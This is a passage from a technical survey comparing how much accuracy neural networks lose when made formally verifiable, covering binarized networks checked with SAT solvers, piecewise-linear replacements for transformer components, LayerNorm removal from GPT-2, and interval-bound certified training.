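Jia and Rinard removed the need for clauses with a solver that reads the counts directly and tallies the known literals for each neuron. If a neuron must be on, which requires at least D true literals, and only D of its literals can still be true, the solver immediately infers that all D are true. On an MNIST network, their solver was more than a hundred times faster than an unmodified SAT solver.

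### Training through a step function

Gradient descent updates each weight according to how a small change in it affects the loss. The sign function is flat on both sides of its jump, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which keeps the sign function when computing the network's output but replaces it with the identity (output equals input) when computing gradients. Training adjusts real-valued weights, and the finished network uses only their signs. Accuracy usually improves if training also sets the gradient to zero wherever the input to the sign function is larger than 1 in absolute value.

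These invented gradients cause trouble in adversarial training, because PGD also relies on gradients to find its perturbed images. Jia and Rinard compared several versions on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Gradient of the sign function | Natural (%) | Robust under PGD (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cutoff at 1 | 35.42 | 22.79 | 11.13 |
| Smooth cutoff (tanh) | 38.79 | 24.98 | 14.70 |
| Smooth cutoff, steepness tuned | 35.17 | 24.69 | 20.08 |
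| The same, plus verifier counterexamples | 35.00 | 26.41 | 22.55 |

The verifier finished every query, so certified accuracy here is the true robust accuracy. In the first row, PGD missed so many counterexamples that the network looked twice as robust as it was. Jia and Rinard tuned the steepness of the cutoff to make PGD succeed as often as possible, which gave training better examples to learn from. In the last ten passes through the data, they also trained on counterexamples that the verifier found where PGD had failed, which is practical only because each query takes milliseconds. Certified accuracy doubled between the first and last rows while natural accuracy barely changed, so training with a weak attack can make binarization seem to reduce accuracy more than it does.

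### Balanced sparsity

Zero weights shorten the counts, but how much they help depends on which layers they are in. The common method, ternary quantization, sets a weight to zero when its hidden value is below a cutoff. In convolutional networks this removes most weights from the large fully connected layer and few from the convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so each weight that remains there appears in many counts.

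Jia and Rinard's alternative, BinMask, gives every weight a second trainable number that decides only whether the weight is kept. Training pushes these numbers down and gradually switches off the less important weights, while the signs of the remaining weights can still change. They compared the two methods on small networks without adversarial training, using 40 test images for the times:

| Dataset and method | Zero weights by layer (%) | Mean solve time (s) | Natural (%) |
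|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ternary | 16, 40, 84, 36 | 756.288 | 97.59 |
| MNIST, BinMask | 91, 90, 83, 92 | 0.002 | 97.35 |
| CIFAR-10, ternary | 16, 48, 84, 23 | 0.267 | 54.78 |
| CIFAR-10, BinMask | 84, 85, 79, 87 | 0.003 | 55.22 |

Overall sparsity was about the same within each pair, at 79% to 84%. The very large speedup on MNIST came with a drop of a quarter of a percentage point in natural accuracy, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly.

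BinMask also seems to make networks more robust. With adversarial training on MNIST at radius 0.3, a ternary network tuned to nearly the same natural accuracy as BinMask (94.72% against 94.31%) was certified on 30% of the 40 images, compared with 52% for BinMask. Only 5% of the ternary queries timed out, which is too few to explain the difference. However, 40 images allow only a rough estimate.

### Lower thresholds

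BinMask was not enough for a larger network with four convolutional layers. On MNIST, 65% of queries for that network still ran past an hour. The remaining difficulty came from the thresholds, which averaged 148. Jia and Rinard write each neuron as "at most b literals are true" and add a penalty to the training loss for every b above 5:

η · max(b − 5, 0)

The factor η sets the strength of the penalty. With a small b, the solver needs to find only a few true literals to determine the neuron's output. A small b also makes the output more predictable. If 20 literals were independent coin flips, a neuron with b = 10 would be on 59% of the time, but one with b = 2 would be on about once in 5,000 tries. A neuron whose output almost never changes is easy for the solver but passes on little information, which is a likely reason the penalty reduces accuracy.

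The results for the larger network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show the tradeoff:

| η | Mean threshold | Mean solve time (s) | Natural (%) | Robust under PGD (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123.8 | 206.037 | 53.91 | 15.32 | not measured on full test set |
| 0.00001 | 3.1 | 0.010 | 40.80 | 27.06 | 19.28 |
| 0.0001 | 2.7 | 0.009 | 38.75 | 26.22 | 18.81 |
| 0.0005 | 2.1 | 0.009 | 35.17 | 24.69 | 20.08 |

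Natural accuracy falls by almost 19 points from the top row to the bottom. Only the first 13 points of that loss came with faster verification. Raising η further, from 0.00001 to 0.0005, lowered natural accuracy by another 5.6 points and raised certified accuracy by less than one point. Jia and Rinard nevertheless used the strongest setting for their main results.

Even in the first 13-point drop, much of the loss came from the network becoming robust rather than from making it verifiable. All four networks had adversarial training, but the one without the penalty hardly became robust. The verifier certified none of 40 test images for it, and only 5% of the queries timed out. The penalty's effect is easier to isolate in networks without adversarial training, where it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 67.46% to 63.18% and mean solve time from about 300 seconds to 1.4 seconds. On MNIST, it lowered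 accuracy from 98.94% to 96.88%.

The training changes reduced verification time more than the new solver did. An unmodified SAT solver needed an average of 0.22 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 network trained with η = 0.0001, while the specialized solver needed 206 seconds for the network trained without the penalty.

### Comparison with real-valued networks

Jia and Rinard binarized the two architectures that Xiao and colleagues had trained for stable ReLUs, and compared their results with the published ones. The arrows below run from the real-valued network to the binarized one:

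| Dataset, radius and network | Natural (%) | Certified (%) | Real-valued timeouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1, small | 98.68 → 97.44 | 94.33 → 89.29 | 0.05 |
| MNIST, 0.1, large | 98.95 → 97.46 | 95.6 → 91.68 | 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3, small | 97.33 → 94.31 | 80.68 → 66.42 | 1.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3, large | 97.54 → 96.36 | 59.6 → 77.59 | 24.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, small | 61.12 → 46.58 | 45.93 → 26.13 | 1.86 |
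| CIFAR-10, 2/255, large | 61.41 → 47.35 | 41.4 → 30.49 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, small | 40.45 → 37.75 | 20.27 → 18.93 | 2.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, large | 42.81 → 35.00 | 19.8 → 22.55 | 5.4 |

No query on a binarized network timed out. Jia and Rinard describe the certified accuracy as "comparable" in most cases. That fits five of the eight rows, if a five-point loss counts as comparable. In the other three, the binarized network trails by 11 to 20 points. Five points is also a large loss when accuracy is high. For the small network on MNIST at 0.1, it nearly doubles the share of images without a proof, from 5.7% to 10.7%.

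The binarized network's 18-point lead on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 shows that developers can prove more about it, but it may not be more robust. Almost a quarter of the queries on the large real-valued network timed out, so that network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 59.6% to 83.7%. The small real-valued network was certified on 80.68% of images at this radius, more than either binarized network.

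The largest losses are on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and robustness training does not account for them. Without adversarial training, the small binarized network reached 55.22% natural accuracy, six points below the real-valued network that was both robust and easy to verify. Stabilizing the real-valued network's ReLUs lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points, whereas the binarized version was 18 points below the network without the stability loss.

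Better training could close part of this gap. The small binarized network trained for 8/255 was certified on 32.18% of images at 2/255, six points more than the one trained for 2/255. Its natural accuracy was nine points lower, so it makes a different tradeoff, but the adversarial training at 2/255 was evidently too weak. The same happened on MNIST, where the large binarized network trained for 0.3 was certified on 93.71% of images at 0.1, only two points behind the real-valued network.

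At 8/255, binarization reduces accuracy very little if the threshold penalty is mild. With η = 0.00001, the large binarized network had 40.80% natural and 19.28% certified accuracy, almost the same as the small real-valued network (40.45% and 20.27%), but it needed more neurons. The real-valued network's own stability loss had also lowered its accuracy by ten points, so both figures are low for this radius.

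Several choices make these differences approximate. Jia and Rinard ran each setting once and did not use data augmentation, the common practice of training on shifted or mirrored copies of images. They also rounded the inputs, in steps of 0.61 on MNIST and about 16/255 on CIFAR-10. With a step of 0.61, a black pixel can brighten by 0.3 without changing what the network receives. Rounding therefore adds some robustness on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Jia and Rinard report that the step size did not noticeably affect natural accuracy.

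Total verification time was 338 to 2,441 times shorter for the binarized networks. Much of the difference comes from the time needed to set up the verification problem. For the small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, setup took 53 of the real-valued verifier's 66 seconds per image, because it has to compute bounds for every neuron around every new image. A BNN's formula depends mainly on its weights, so the verifier can reuse most of it from image to image. The real-valued times came from Xiao and colleagues' paper, so the ratios compare BNNs with a 2018 verifier and may also reflect different computers.

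Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) found a smaller speedup without a SAT solver. In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, they wrote each sign function as linear constraints with one 0-or-1 variable, much as other verifiers do for an unstable ReLU. Their MNIST results were as follows:

| Radius and network | Natural (%) | Certified (%) | Mean time (s) |
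|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, real-valued | 98.22 | 94.33 | 5.47 |
| 0.1, binarized | 95.6 | 88.24 | 0.223 |
| 0.3, real-valued | 98.22 | 80.68 | 7.12 |
| 0.3, binarized | 95.6 | 61.78 | 0.194 |

The real-valued times and certified accuracies match Xiao and colleagues' published results exactly, but the natural accuracy of 98.22% does not, so it probably belongs to a different network. Even so, the 2.6-point loss in natural accuracy is a better guide than the losses in certified accuracy. Lazarus and Kochenderfer did not tune their training, and they turned every pixel black or white before it entered the binarized network. A change of 0.1 can then affect only pixels close to the cutoff, which may explain how a very simple training setup reached 88% certified accuracy. The photographs in CIFAR-10 have far more intermediate values, so the same step would help much less there.

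Fast proofs also make more complicated systems practical to verify. Jia and Rinard combined their two MNIST networks for radius 0.3 into a system that gives no answer when they disagree. An attacker could force a wrong answer on 17.21% of the test images, compared with 22.41% for the large network alone. But natural accuracy fell from 96.36% to 93.32%, and an attacker might still be able to stop the system from answering.

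### Binarized networks on ImageNet

Outside verification, researchers have brought binarized networks much closer to the accuracy of full-precision ones. XNOR-Net (2016) reached 51.2% on ImageNet with the ResNet-18 architecture, compared with 69.3% for the full-precision version. Bi-Real Net (2018) raised the binarized accuracy to 56.4%. ReActNet (2020) reached 69.4% with a different architecture, within about three points of its full-precision counterpart. BNext (2022) passed 80%, but with a much larger network, so that figure does not show how much accuracy binarization loses at a fixed size.

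These networks keep real numbers where doing so helps accuracy most. The first and last layers usually stay real-valued, and XNOR-Net multiplies the binary results by real scaling factors. Bi-Real Net adds shortcuts that carry real-valued signals past the binarized layers. For a neuron that receives such a signal, counting the true literals is no longer enough to determine the output. Jia and Rinard's networks have no such shortcuts and also round their inputs. The three-point gap for ReActNet is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of a network that a SAT solver can handle.

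Lazarus and Kochenderfer's mixed-integer method can represent partly binarized networks, including those with shortcuts, but they tested it only on MNIST and a small aircraft controller. Each remaining real-valued ReLU can also bring back the case splits that binarization removes. Jia and Rinard's exact proofs go no further than CIFAR-10, where their best binarized network without robustness training or a threshold penalty had 69.25% natural accuracy.

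### Truth tables and logic gates

A network can be discrete without having binary weights. *Truth-Table Net* (Benamira et al., 2022) allows real-valued weights inside each convolutional filter but restricts the filter to a few binary inputs. Nine inputs have only 512 possible combinations, so after training, a program can run the filter on all of them, record the outputs in a truth table, and turn the table into a short formula for a SAT solver. Each extra input doubles the table, so 12 inputs need 4,096 rows.

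Benamira et al. report high certified accuracy, fast verification and no timeouts, and present their design as a compromise between existing complete methods. A later truth-table network can be converted entirely into logic gates but reached only 41% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for a full-precision ResNet-18.

Logic-gate networks have no weights after training. Each neuron takes two binary inputs and applies one of the 16 possible two-input logic functions, such as NAND or XOR. During training, each neuron computes a weighted mixture of real-valued versions of these functions, so gradient descent can learn which function to use without a straight-through estimator. After training, each neuron keeps only the function with the largest weight.

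These gates are simple to encode for a SAT solver. A NAND gate takes three clauses, whereas a BNN neuron that counts up to 50 among 100 literals needs about 5,000 helper variables in the encoding of Narodytska and colleagues. Verification can still be hard, because a large enough circuit can represent any SAT problem. Logic-gate networks have also become fairly accurate. In 2024, Petersen and colleagues reached 86.29% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates. That network is far larger than the ones Jia and Rinard verified, and natural accuracy does not measure robustness.

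*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) applies SAT solving to global robustness and fairness, properties that cover the whole input space instead of a box around one image. Earlier verification of related networks had covered only local robustness, and the paper describes its work as a first step. The natural accuracy of logic-gate networks is therefore much better documented than how much accuracy they would lose to robustness training and proofs.

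### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can have bugs, and a wrong "robust" verdict is hard to notice because it comes with no counterexample to test. Verification tools have repeatedly given incorrect answers in the annual competition for neural network verifiers, according to Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025). SAT solvers have long addressed this problem by recording each step of their proofs so that a much simpler program can check it. Jia and Rinard's solver could not produce such a record because the standard proof format cannot express steps that use counts.

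Yang and colleagues extended the format so that whenever their solver derives a clause from a neuron, it records the clause, the neuron and the known facts it used. The checker repeats that step and accepts the clause only if it follows. The checker has a machine-checked proof of correctness that extends down to its machine code. Early on, this approach exposed an error in their solver, which failed to update some negated literals and so derived false conclusions.

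They tested the system on 960 queries from *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019), which cover BNNs in four architectures saved at different stages of training. The new solver settled all 125 queries that had no counterexample, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs within 500 seconds. The best alternative that also produced checked proofs managed 77. The new solver was also about twice as fast as Jia and Rinard's across all 960 queries when neither had to write proofs.

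In the other 835 queries, or 87%, a counterexample existed. For such networks it may be more useful to know how many allowed inputs change the label. The 2019 work estimated this number with a model counter, a program that counts the solutions of a formula. The counter adds random constraints that each cut the number of solutions roughly in half. When few enough solutions remain to list, it counts them and doubles the count once for each constraint it added. If 30 solutions remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is about 31 million.

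Yang and colleagues made these counts checkable too. Their system produced a confirmed estimate for 827 of the 960 queries within 5,000 seconds, compared with 41 for the earlier checkable method. Each estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. They don't report the networks' sizes or accuracies, so these results measure the computing time needed to check a proof but not the accuracy developers give up to obtain one.

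## Piecewise-linear layers in place of smooth ones

A milder restriction than binarization keeps real-valued weights but requires every function in the network to consist of straight segments or, with several inputs, flat pieces. In most published experiments, replacing one smooth component with a simpler one lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point, or raised a language model's loss by less than 0.1. The largest drop was in adversarially trained image networks, where using ReLUs instead of smooth activations lowered robustness by nine points. Most of these experiments were meant to produce faster or more interpretable models, so they measured the lost accuracy but not any gain in verification.

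### Flat pieces and curves

To avoid a case split, a verifier encloses a function between two straight lines. For a ReLU with inputs between −1 and 1, the lowest line that stays above the function runs from (−1, 0) to (1, 1). At zero, this line is 0.5 too high. Splitting the range at zero removes the error.

For x² on the same range, the lowest line above the curve is the constant 1, which is 1 too high at x = 0. Splitting the range at x = 0 reduces the largest error to 1/4. Each further halving of the intervals divides the error by four, but it never reaches zero.

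*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) presents a family of verifiers for piecewise-linear networks, in which a finite number of splits leaves only linear problems. With smooth functions, a verifier can still prove a property once its error is smaller than the margin by which the property holds, but no fixed number of splits is guaranteed to be enough.

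### The curved parts of a transformer

Most language models and many image models are transformers. They process a sequence of tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image), each represented by a vector. Attention layers mix information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Several standard components are not piecewise linear:

- GELU and SiLU are smooth activations. GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and SiLU is x / (1 + e⁻ˣ).
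- SwiGLU computes two linear functions of the token, a and b, and outputs SiLU(a) · b. Its ReLU version, ReGLU, outputs ReLU(a) · b, which is still curved. If a and b both equal x, the output is x² for positive x.
- Softmax turns attention scores into weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum.
- Layer normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which changes with every input. Batch normalization uses fixed constants once training is over, so it is linear in the finished network.

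A vision transformer with ReLU activations still contains other nonlinear operations, including products, quotients, squares, square roots and exponentials (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024, *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*).

Replacing softmax with ReLU does not make attention piecewise linear either. For a sequence of L tokens, the output for token i becomes

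(1/L) · Σⱼ ReLU(qᵢ · kⱼ) · vⱼ

where the query q, the key k and the value v are linear functions of the tokens. Wherever the ReLU is on, the formula multiplies three linear functions of the input. With a single token x and all weights equal to 1, the output is x³. A truly piecewise-linear transformer would need another way of mixing tokens, such as fixed attention weights that do not depend on the input.

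### Activations in language models

The cleanest comparisons swap the activation before training, so that each model learns with its own activation from the start. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared activations this way, training models with 223 million parameters for 524,288 steps each. The loss it reports is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so a rise of 0.01 means a probability about 1% lower. SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and XSum tests summarization.

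| Feed-forward layer | Piecewise linear | Final loss | SuperGLUE | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | yes | 1.865 | 69.72 | 16.94 |
| GELU | no | 1.863 | 70.36 | 17.10 |
| ReGLU | no | 1.832 | 70.63 | 17.38 |
| GEGLU (GELU with a product) | no | 1.807 | 72.36 | 17.69 |
| SwiGLU | no | 1.806 | 70.90 | 17.51 |

Replacing GELU with ReLU raised the loss by 0.002, less than the variation of about 0.005 between repeated runs earlier in training. Replacing SwiGLU with ReLU raised it by 0.059. Making SwiGLU piecewise linear requires both replacing SiLU with ReLU and removing the product. Based on the result for ReGLU, which makes only the first change, replacing SiLU accounts for roughly 0.026 of the increase and removing the product for roughly 0.033.

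The earlier *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) also reported a higher score for the smooth layer, with SuperGLUE averages of 72.76 for ReLU, 73.66 for ReGLU and 74.56 for SwiGLU. However, scores after fine-tuning are noisier than pretraining loss. In the 2021 comparison, GEGLU beat SwiGLU by 1.5 points on SuperGLUE although their losses were almost identical.

The larger gap is the relevant one for current models. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU, and says the reasons for its success are poorly understood. So there is little basis for extrapolating the 0.059 from a model with 223 million parameters to one a thousand times larger.

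Fine-tuning can apparently restore accuracy after a pretrained model's smooth activations are replaced with ReLUs. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) reports that three pretrained language models reached the same accuracy after fine-tuning whether they used GELU, SiLU or ReLU. The aim was to save computation by skipping the zeros that ReLUs produce. Adding more ReLUs after the normalization layers cut the arithmetic needed to run a model by up to a factor of three, but a verifier might have to make more case splits to handle them. In a model with SwiGLU layers, changing only the activation gives ReGLU, which still contains the product.

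### ReLU attention in image models

Image transformers lose very little accuracy when ReLU replaces softmax during training. *Interpret Vision Transformers as ConvNets with Dynamic Convolutions* (2023) tested this on DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, by replacing softmax with a ReLU multiplied by a constant. In four pairs of runs, ImageNet accuracy changed as follows:

| Softmax (%) | Scaled ReLU (%) | Change (points) |
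|---|---|---|
| 80.53 | 80.03 | −0.50 |
| 80.96 | 80.93 | −0.03 |
| 81.13 | 81.24 | +0.11 |
| 80.50 | 80.57 | +0.07 |

The average change is about −0.1 points, and the direction varies with the other settings.

The result also holds for larger models. *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023) covers small to large transformers trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet-21k, a bigger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. ReLU attention approached or matched softmax as the models grew. Dividing by the sequence length, as in the formula above, was important, and earlier attempts had left it out. These transformers applied layer normalization to their queries and keys, so attention still contained a division and a square root as well as the products.

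*SimA* (2022) goes further and removes every exponential from DeiT-S. It drops softmax and instead divides the queries and keys by sums of their absolute values. Replacing GELU with ReLU in that network lowered accuracy by another 0.2 points, to 79.6%. The division was hard to avoid, because several training runs without it on a related architecture all failed to converge.

There is less evidence for language. *HSR-Enhanced Sparse Attention Acceleration* (2024) cites earlier work in which ReLU attention outperformed softmax in machine translation, especially when the model could attend to many stored items. The goal of all these studies was speed or a better understanding of attention. Their models were trained with the replacement from the start, so they needed no separate repair phase.

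### Removing layer normalization from GPT-2

Layer normalization keeps training stable, so it is hard to leave out from the start. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, therefore removed it from trained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, to make the models easier to interpret. They replaced the changing standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over a batch of text, which makes the layer linear.

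Replacing all the normalization layers at once damaged the models beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time, training the model briefly after each replacement until it recovered. They also added a loss term that kept the standard deviation similar from token to token, so that a fixed number could replace it.

The whole process took 300 to 800 fine-tuning steps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. As a control, they fine-tuned copies with LayerNorm for the same number of steps. The losses on held-out OpenWebText were:

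| Model | Steps | Original | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, without | Loss from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 500 | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 600 | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 800 | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The control matters because extra training on similar text made all the models without LayerNorm better than the originals. Compared with the control, removing LayerNorm made the correct token between 1% and 7% less probable. Training for longer did not close the gap. The drop was smaller in the three larger models than in the smallest one, but it did not keep shrinking with size.

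Averages can hide failures on unusual text. On the Pile, a more varied collection, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original. Its median loss was almost normal, at 1.09 against 1.01, so a few sequences caused nearly all of the increase in the average. When Baroni and colleagues excluded sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the average fell to 2.40. This failure is a serious problem for verification because a proof has to cover rare inputs too.

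*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a simpler procedure that fades out all the internal LayerNorms together during fine-tuning. The losses were in the same range for all four model sizes, but the final LayerNorm stayed in place. That layer divides every entry of the last vector by the same positive number, which by itself could not change which token scores highest. But GPT-2's LayerNorms then add learned constants, so the division can affect which token wins.

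Removing LayerNorm left GPT-2's softmax attention and GELU activations in place. Each measured loss therefore comes from changing one component. Adding the losses together would give only a guess at the effect of changing all the components, since the model may be less able to compensate for several changes at once.

### Smooth activations under adversarial training

ReLUs appear to reduce accuracy more in robust networks than in ordinary networks. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) replaced the ReLUs in ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with smooth approximations and trained it adversarially on ImageNet. Empirical robust accuracy was 9.3 points lower with the piecewise-linear ReLUs (33.0%) than with the smooth approximations (42.3%), and natural accuracy was 0.9 points lower. The smooth approximations required no additional computation.

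The proposed explanation is that a ReLU's slope jumps at zero. Adversarial training uses slopes both to find damaging images and to update the weights, and smooth slopes help with both. Weak attacks probably do not explain the ReLU network's lower score, since they would have raised it. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) describes a separate study that confirmed the advantage of smooth activations, and singles out SiLU as a good choice.

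Most estimates of the accuracy lost to verifiability omit this loss. Xiao and colleagues, for example, compared ReLU networks trained with and without a stability term in the training loss. If a smooth network would have been the better robust baseline, their comparison understates the total accuracy loss. The ImageNet figure can't be used to estimate by how much, because Xiao and colleagues used far smaller networks and images.

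### How far verifiers can handle curves

The restriction would be unnecessary if verifiers could handle smooth functions equally well. Shi and colleagues extended branch and bound to smooth functions in a method called GenBaB. It encloses each curve between two lines, as for a ReLU, but chooses the split point that leaves the smallest total area between the lines on both sides. GenBaB looks up these points in a table computed in advance, which took between 49 seconds and about 13 minutes to build, depending on the functions.

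They tested it on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 1/255, with 300 seconds per image. The following table shows how many images the verifier could prove robust:

| Network | Images tried | No splits | Splits on ReLUs only | Splits on all functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 28 | – | 58 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 44 | – | 82 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 500 | 100 | 27 | – | 39 |
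| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

These shares cover only the images left after Shi and colleagues removed those that a simpler method could verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample, so they are not certified accuracies.

Splitting clearly helps with GELU, but much less as the network or the radius grows. At 8/255, it raised the number of verified images for the smaller GELU network only from 34 to 35. In the ReLU transformers, nearly all of the improvement came from splitting the ReLUs. Also splitting the products, quotients and exponentials added only one or two images. This suggests that piecewise-linear activations remain useful even in an otherwise smooth network, but it is not a controlled test, because Shi and colleagues did not verify a GELU version of the same transformers.

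*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of two vision transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The benchmark's designers made the networks shallow and narrow and replaced layer normalization with batch normalization. The two networks reached natural accuracies of 59.78% and 62.21% on CIFAR-10. There is no matching pair with layer normalization, so these figures do not show how the replacement affected accuracy.

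The best tool, α,β-CROWN, which includes GenBaB, proved 125 of the 200 transformer queries at radius 1/255 within 100 seconds each. PyRAT proved 83 and NeuralSAT 67, and none of the other four tools solved any. PyRAT accepts smooth functions such as sigmoid and softmax, but its developers claim completeness only for ReLU networks.

For comparison, α,β-CROWN proved 100 of 200 queries under the same time limit on ReLU networks for CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR. About 36 of the 200 queries had known counterexamples, so it proved around 61% of the rest, close to the 62.5% for the transformers. The ReLU networks had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, at least thirty times as many as the transformers. They could be verified at this larger size partly because they were trained with a bounding method in the loss, whereas the transformers mainly had adversarial training.

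Verifiers sometimes have to handle smooth functions even when the network has none. In a power-grid benchmark, a ReLU network predicts how to run the generators, and the verifier checks the plan against physical constraints that contain sines, squares and products. In an earlier edition of this benchmark, Shi and colleagues proved all 22 queries that had no known counterexample, and 16 with splitting turned off. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 63 of 69 queries, on networks with up to 680,000 parameters.

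## Certified training with interval bounds

Certified training puts the verifier's bounds into the training loss, so that gradient descent moves the weights toward values that make proofs easy. In the most carefully tuned comparison on a single architecture, this lowered natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 10 percentage points at radius 2/255 and 24 points at 8/255. These drops were in addition to the 3 and 13 points lost to adversarial training. On MNIST, the additional drop was below one point.

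### The interval loss

Gowal and colleagues describe the possible values of each neuron by a centre μ and a radius r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b changes them as follows:

new centre = W·μ + b

new radius = |W|·r

|W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W, so a weight of −3 widens an interval as much as a weight of +3. For a ReLU, it is simpler to apply the function directly to the interval's lower and upper limits, μ − r and μ + r.

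Suppose the input is (0.6, 0.2), the perturbation radius is 0.1, and the network has two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.7). Before the ReLUs, the neurons' intervals have centres 0.4 and 0.1 and radius 0.2, so they are [0.2, 0.6] and [−0.1, 0.3]. The ReLU leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into [0, 0.3].

Suppose the logit of the correct class is h₁ + h₂ and the logit of the only wrong class is h₂. The first lies in [0.2, 0.9] and the second in [0, 0.3]. The lowest correct logit minus the highest wrong one is −0.1, so these bounds can't verify the prediction. Gowal and colleagues instead subtract the logits before computing the last bounds. This cancels h₂, which occurs in both logits, and leaves h₁, so the margin is at least 0.2.

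With one such worst-case margin mᵢ for each wrong class i, the loss is the usual cross-entropy:

interval loss = log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ))

In the example, the interval loss is log(1 + e^(−0.2)), or about 0.60. The unmodified input has a margin of 0.4 and an ordinary loss of about 0.51. The interval loss is never lower than the loss under the worst allowed perturbation. If the interval loss for an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), every margin must be positive, so the network is provably robust on that image.

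Training on this loss from the start is unstable, so Gowal and colleagues begin with a radius of zero and raise it slowly to the target. They also begin with the ordinary loss alone and shift half the weight to the interval loss. By the end of training, the network has adapted so that the intervals are almost exact. On MNIST at radius 0.3, intervals alone certified 91.79% of the test images, and a solver that needs far more computation raised this only to 91.95%. On CIFAR-10, the two figures were 31.56% and 32.04% at 8/255, but 44.12% and 50.02% at 2/255, where the intervals stayed looser.

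The method is also fast, because computing the bounds takes about as long as two passes through the network. For a small network, one epoch on MNIST took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for standard training and 8.5 for adversarial training.

### Why the bounds widen with depth

Interval bounds treat neurons as independent, and the resulting error compounds from layer to layer. For example, a layer might output the sum and the difference of its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The interval radius of each output is 2, which is exact. A second copy of the layer adds the sum to the difference and gets 2x₁. The true radius is still 2, but the interval radius is 4. Six such layers compute 8x₁, with a true radius of 8 and an interval radius of 64. The ratio of the interval radius to the true radius doubles every two layers, which fits Mao and colleagues' general observation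 that the error grows exponentially with depth.

Gradient descent can easily narrow the intervals by making weights smaller or by pushing a neuron's upper limit below zero, so that the ReLU outputs exactly zero and its interval has zero width. Sometimes it can do this without reducing accuracy. For example, a network that needs only 2x₁ can use a single weight of 2 and drop the rest. But if the classification depends on both a ReLU of the sum and a ReLU of the difference, the network can't be simplified this way, and training has to weaken a useful feature or accept a high loss.

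Propagation tightness measures this pressure. It is the exact radius divided by the interval radius, after replacing the ReLU network near an image with a linear one. The six-layer example has a tightness of 1/8. A value near 1 means the intervals are almost exact, which requires strong constraints on the weights. At small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found that networks with lower tightness had higher certified accuracy without exception, and the best had tightness close to 0. At large radii the relationship was unclear, although all the networks were much tighter. Much of the tightening is therefore unnecessary at small radii, but more of it is needed at large radii.

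In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), Shi, Wang and colleagues reduced the problem at the start of training. They scaled the initial weights so that the intervals grow at a constant rate from layer to layer, added a temporary penalty that controls which neurons are on, and put batch normalization before every ReLU. Mao and colleagues use these changes in every interval-based method they test.

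### Tighter bounds, smaller boxes and mixed losses

CROWN-IBP computes intervals for the hidden layers, then encloses each ReLU between two lines and traces the final margins back through the network. This tightens the bounds because shared terms can cancel, but it takes about twice as long as using intervals alone.

SABR first runs an attack to find a damaging image x′ within the allowed perturbations, then computes interval bounds only on a smaller box around x′. The best boxes that Mao and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 had 0.1 times the training radius at 2/255 and 0.7 times at 8/255.

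TAPS splits the network in two. It computes interval bounds for the first part, then attacks the second part from within the resulting box of hidden values. The intervals overestimate the worst case and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class, because a proof has to exclude all of them. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

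MTL-IBP mixes two losses:

loss = (1 − t) × attack loss + t × interval loss

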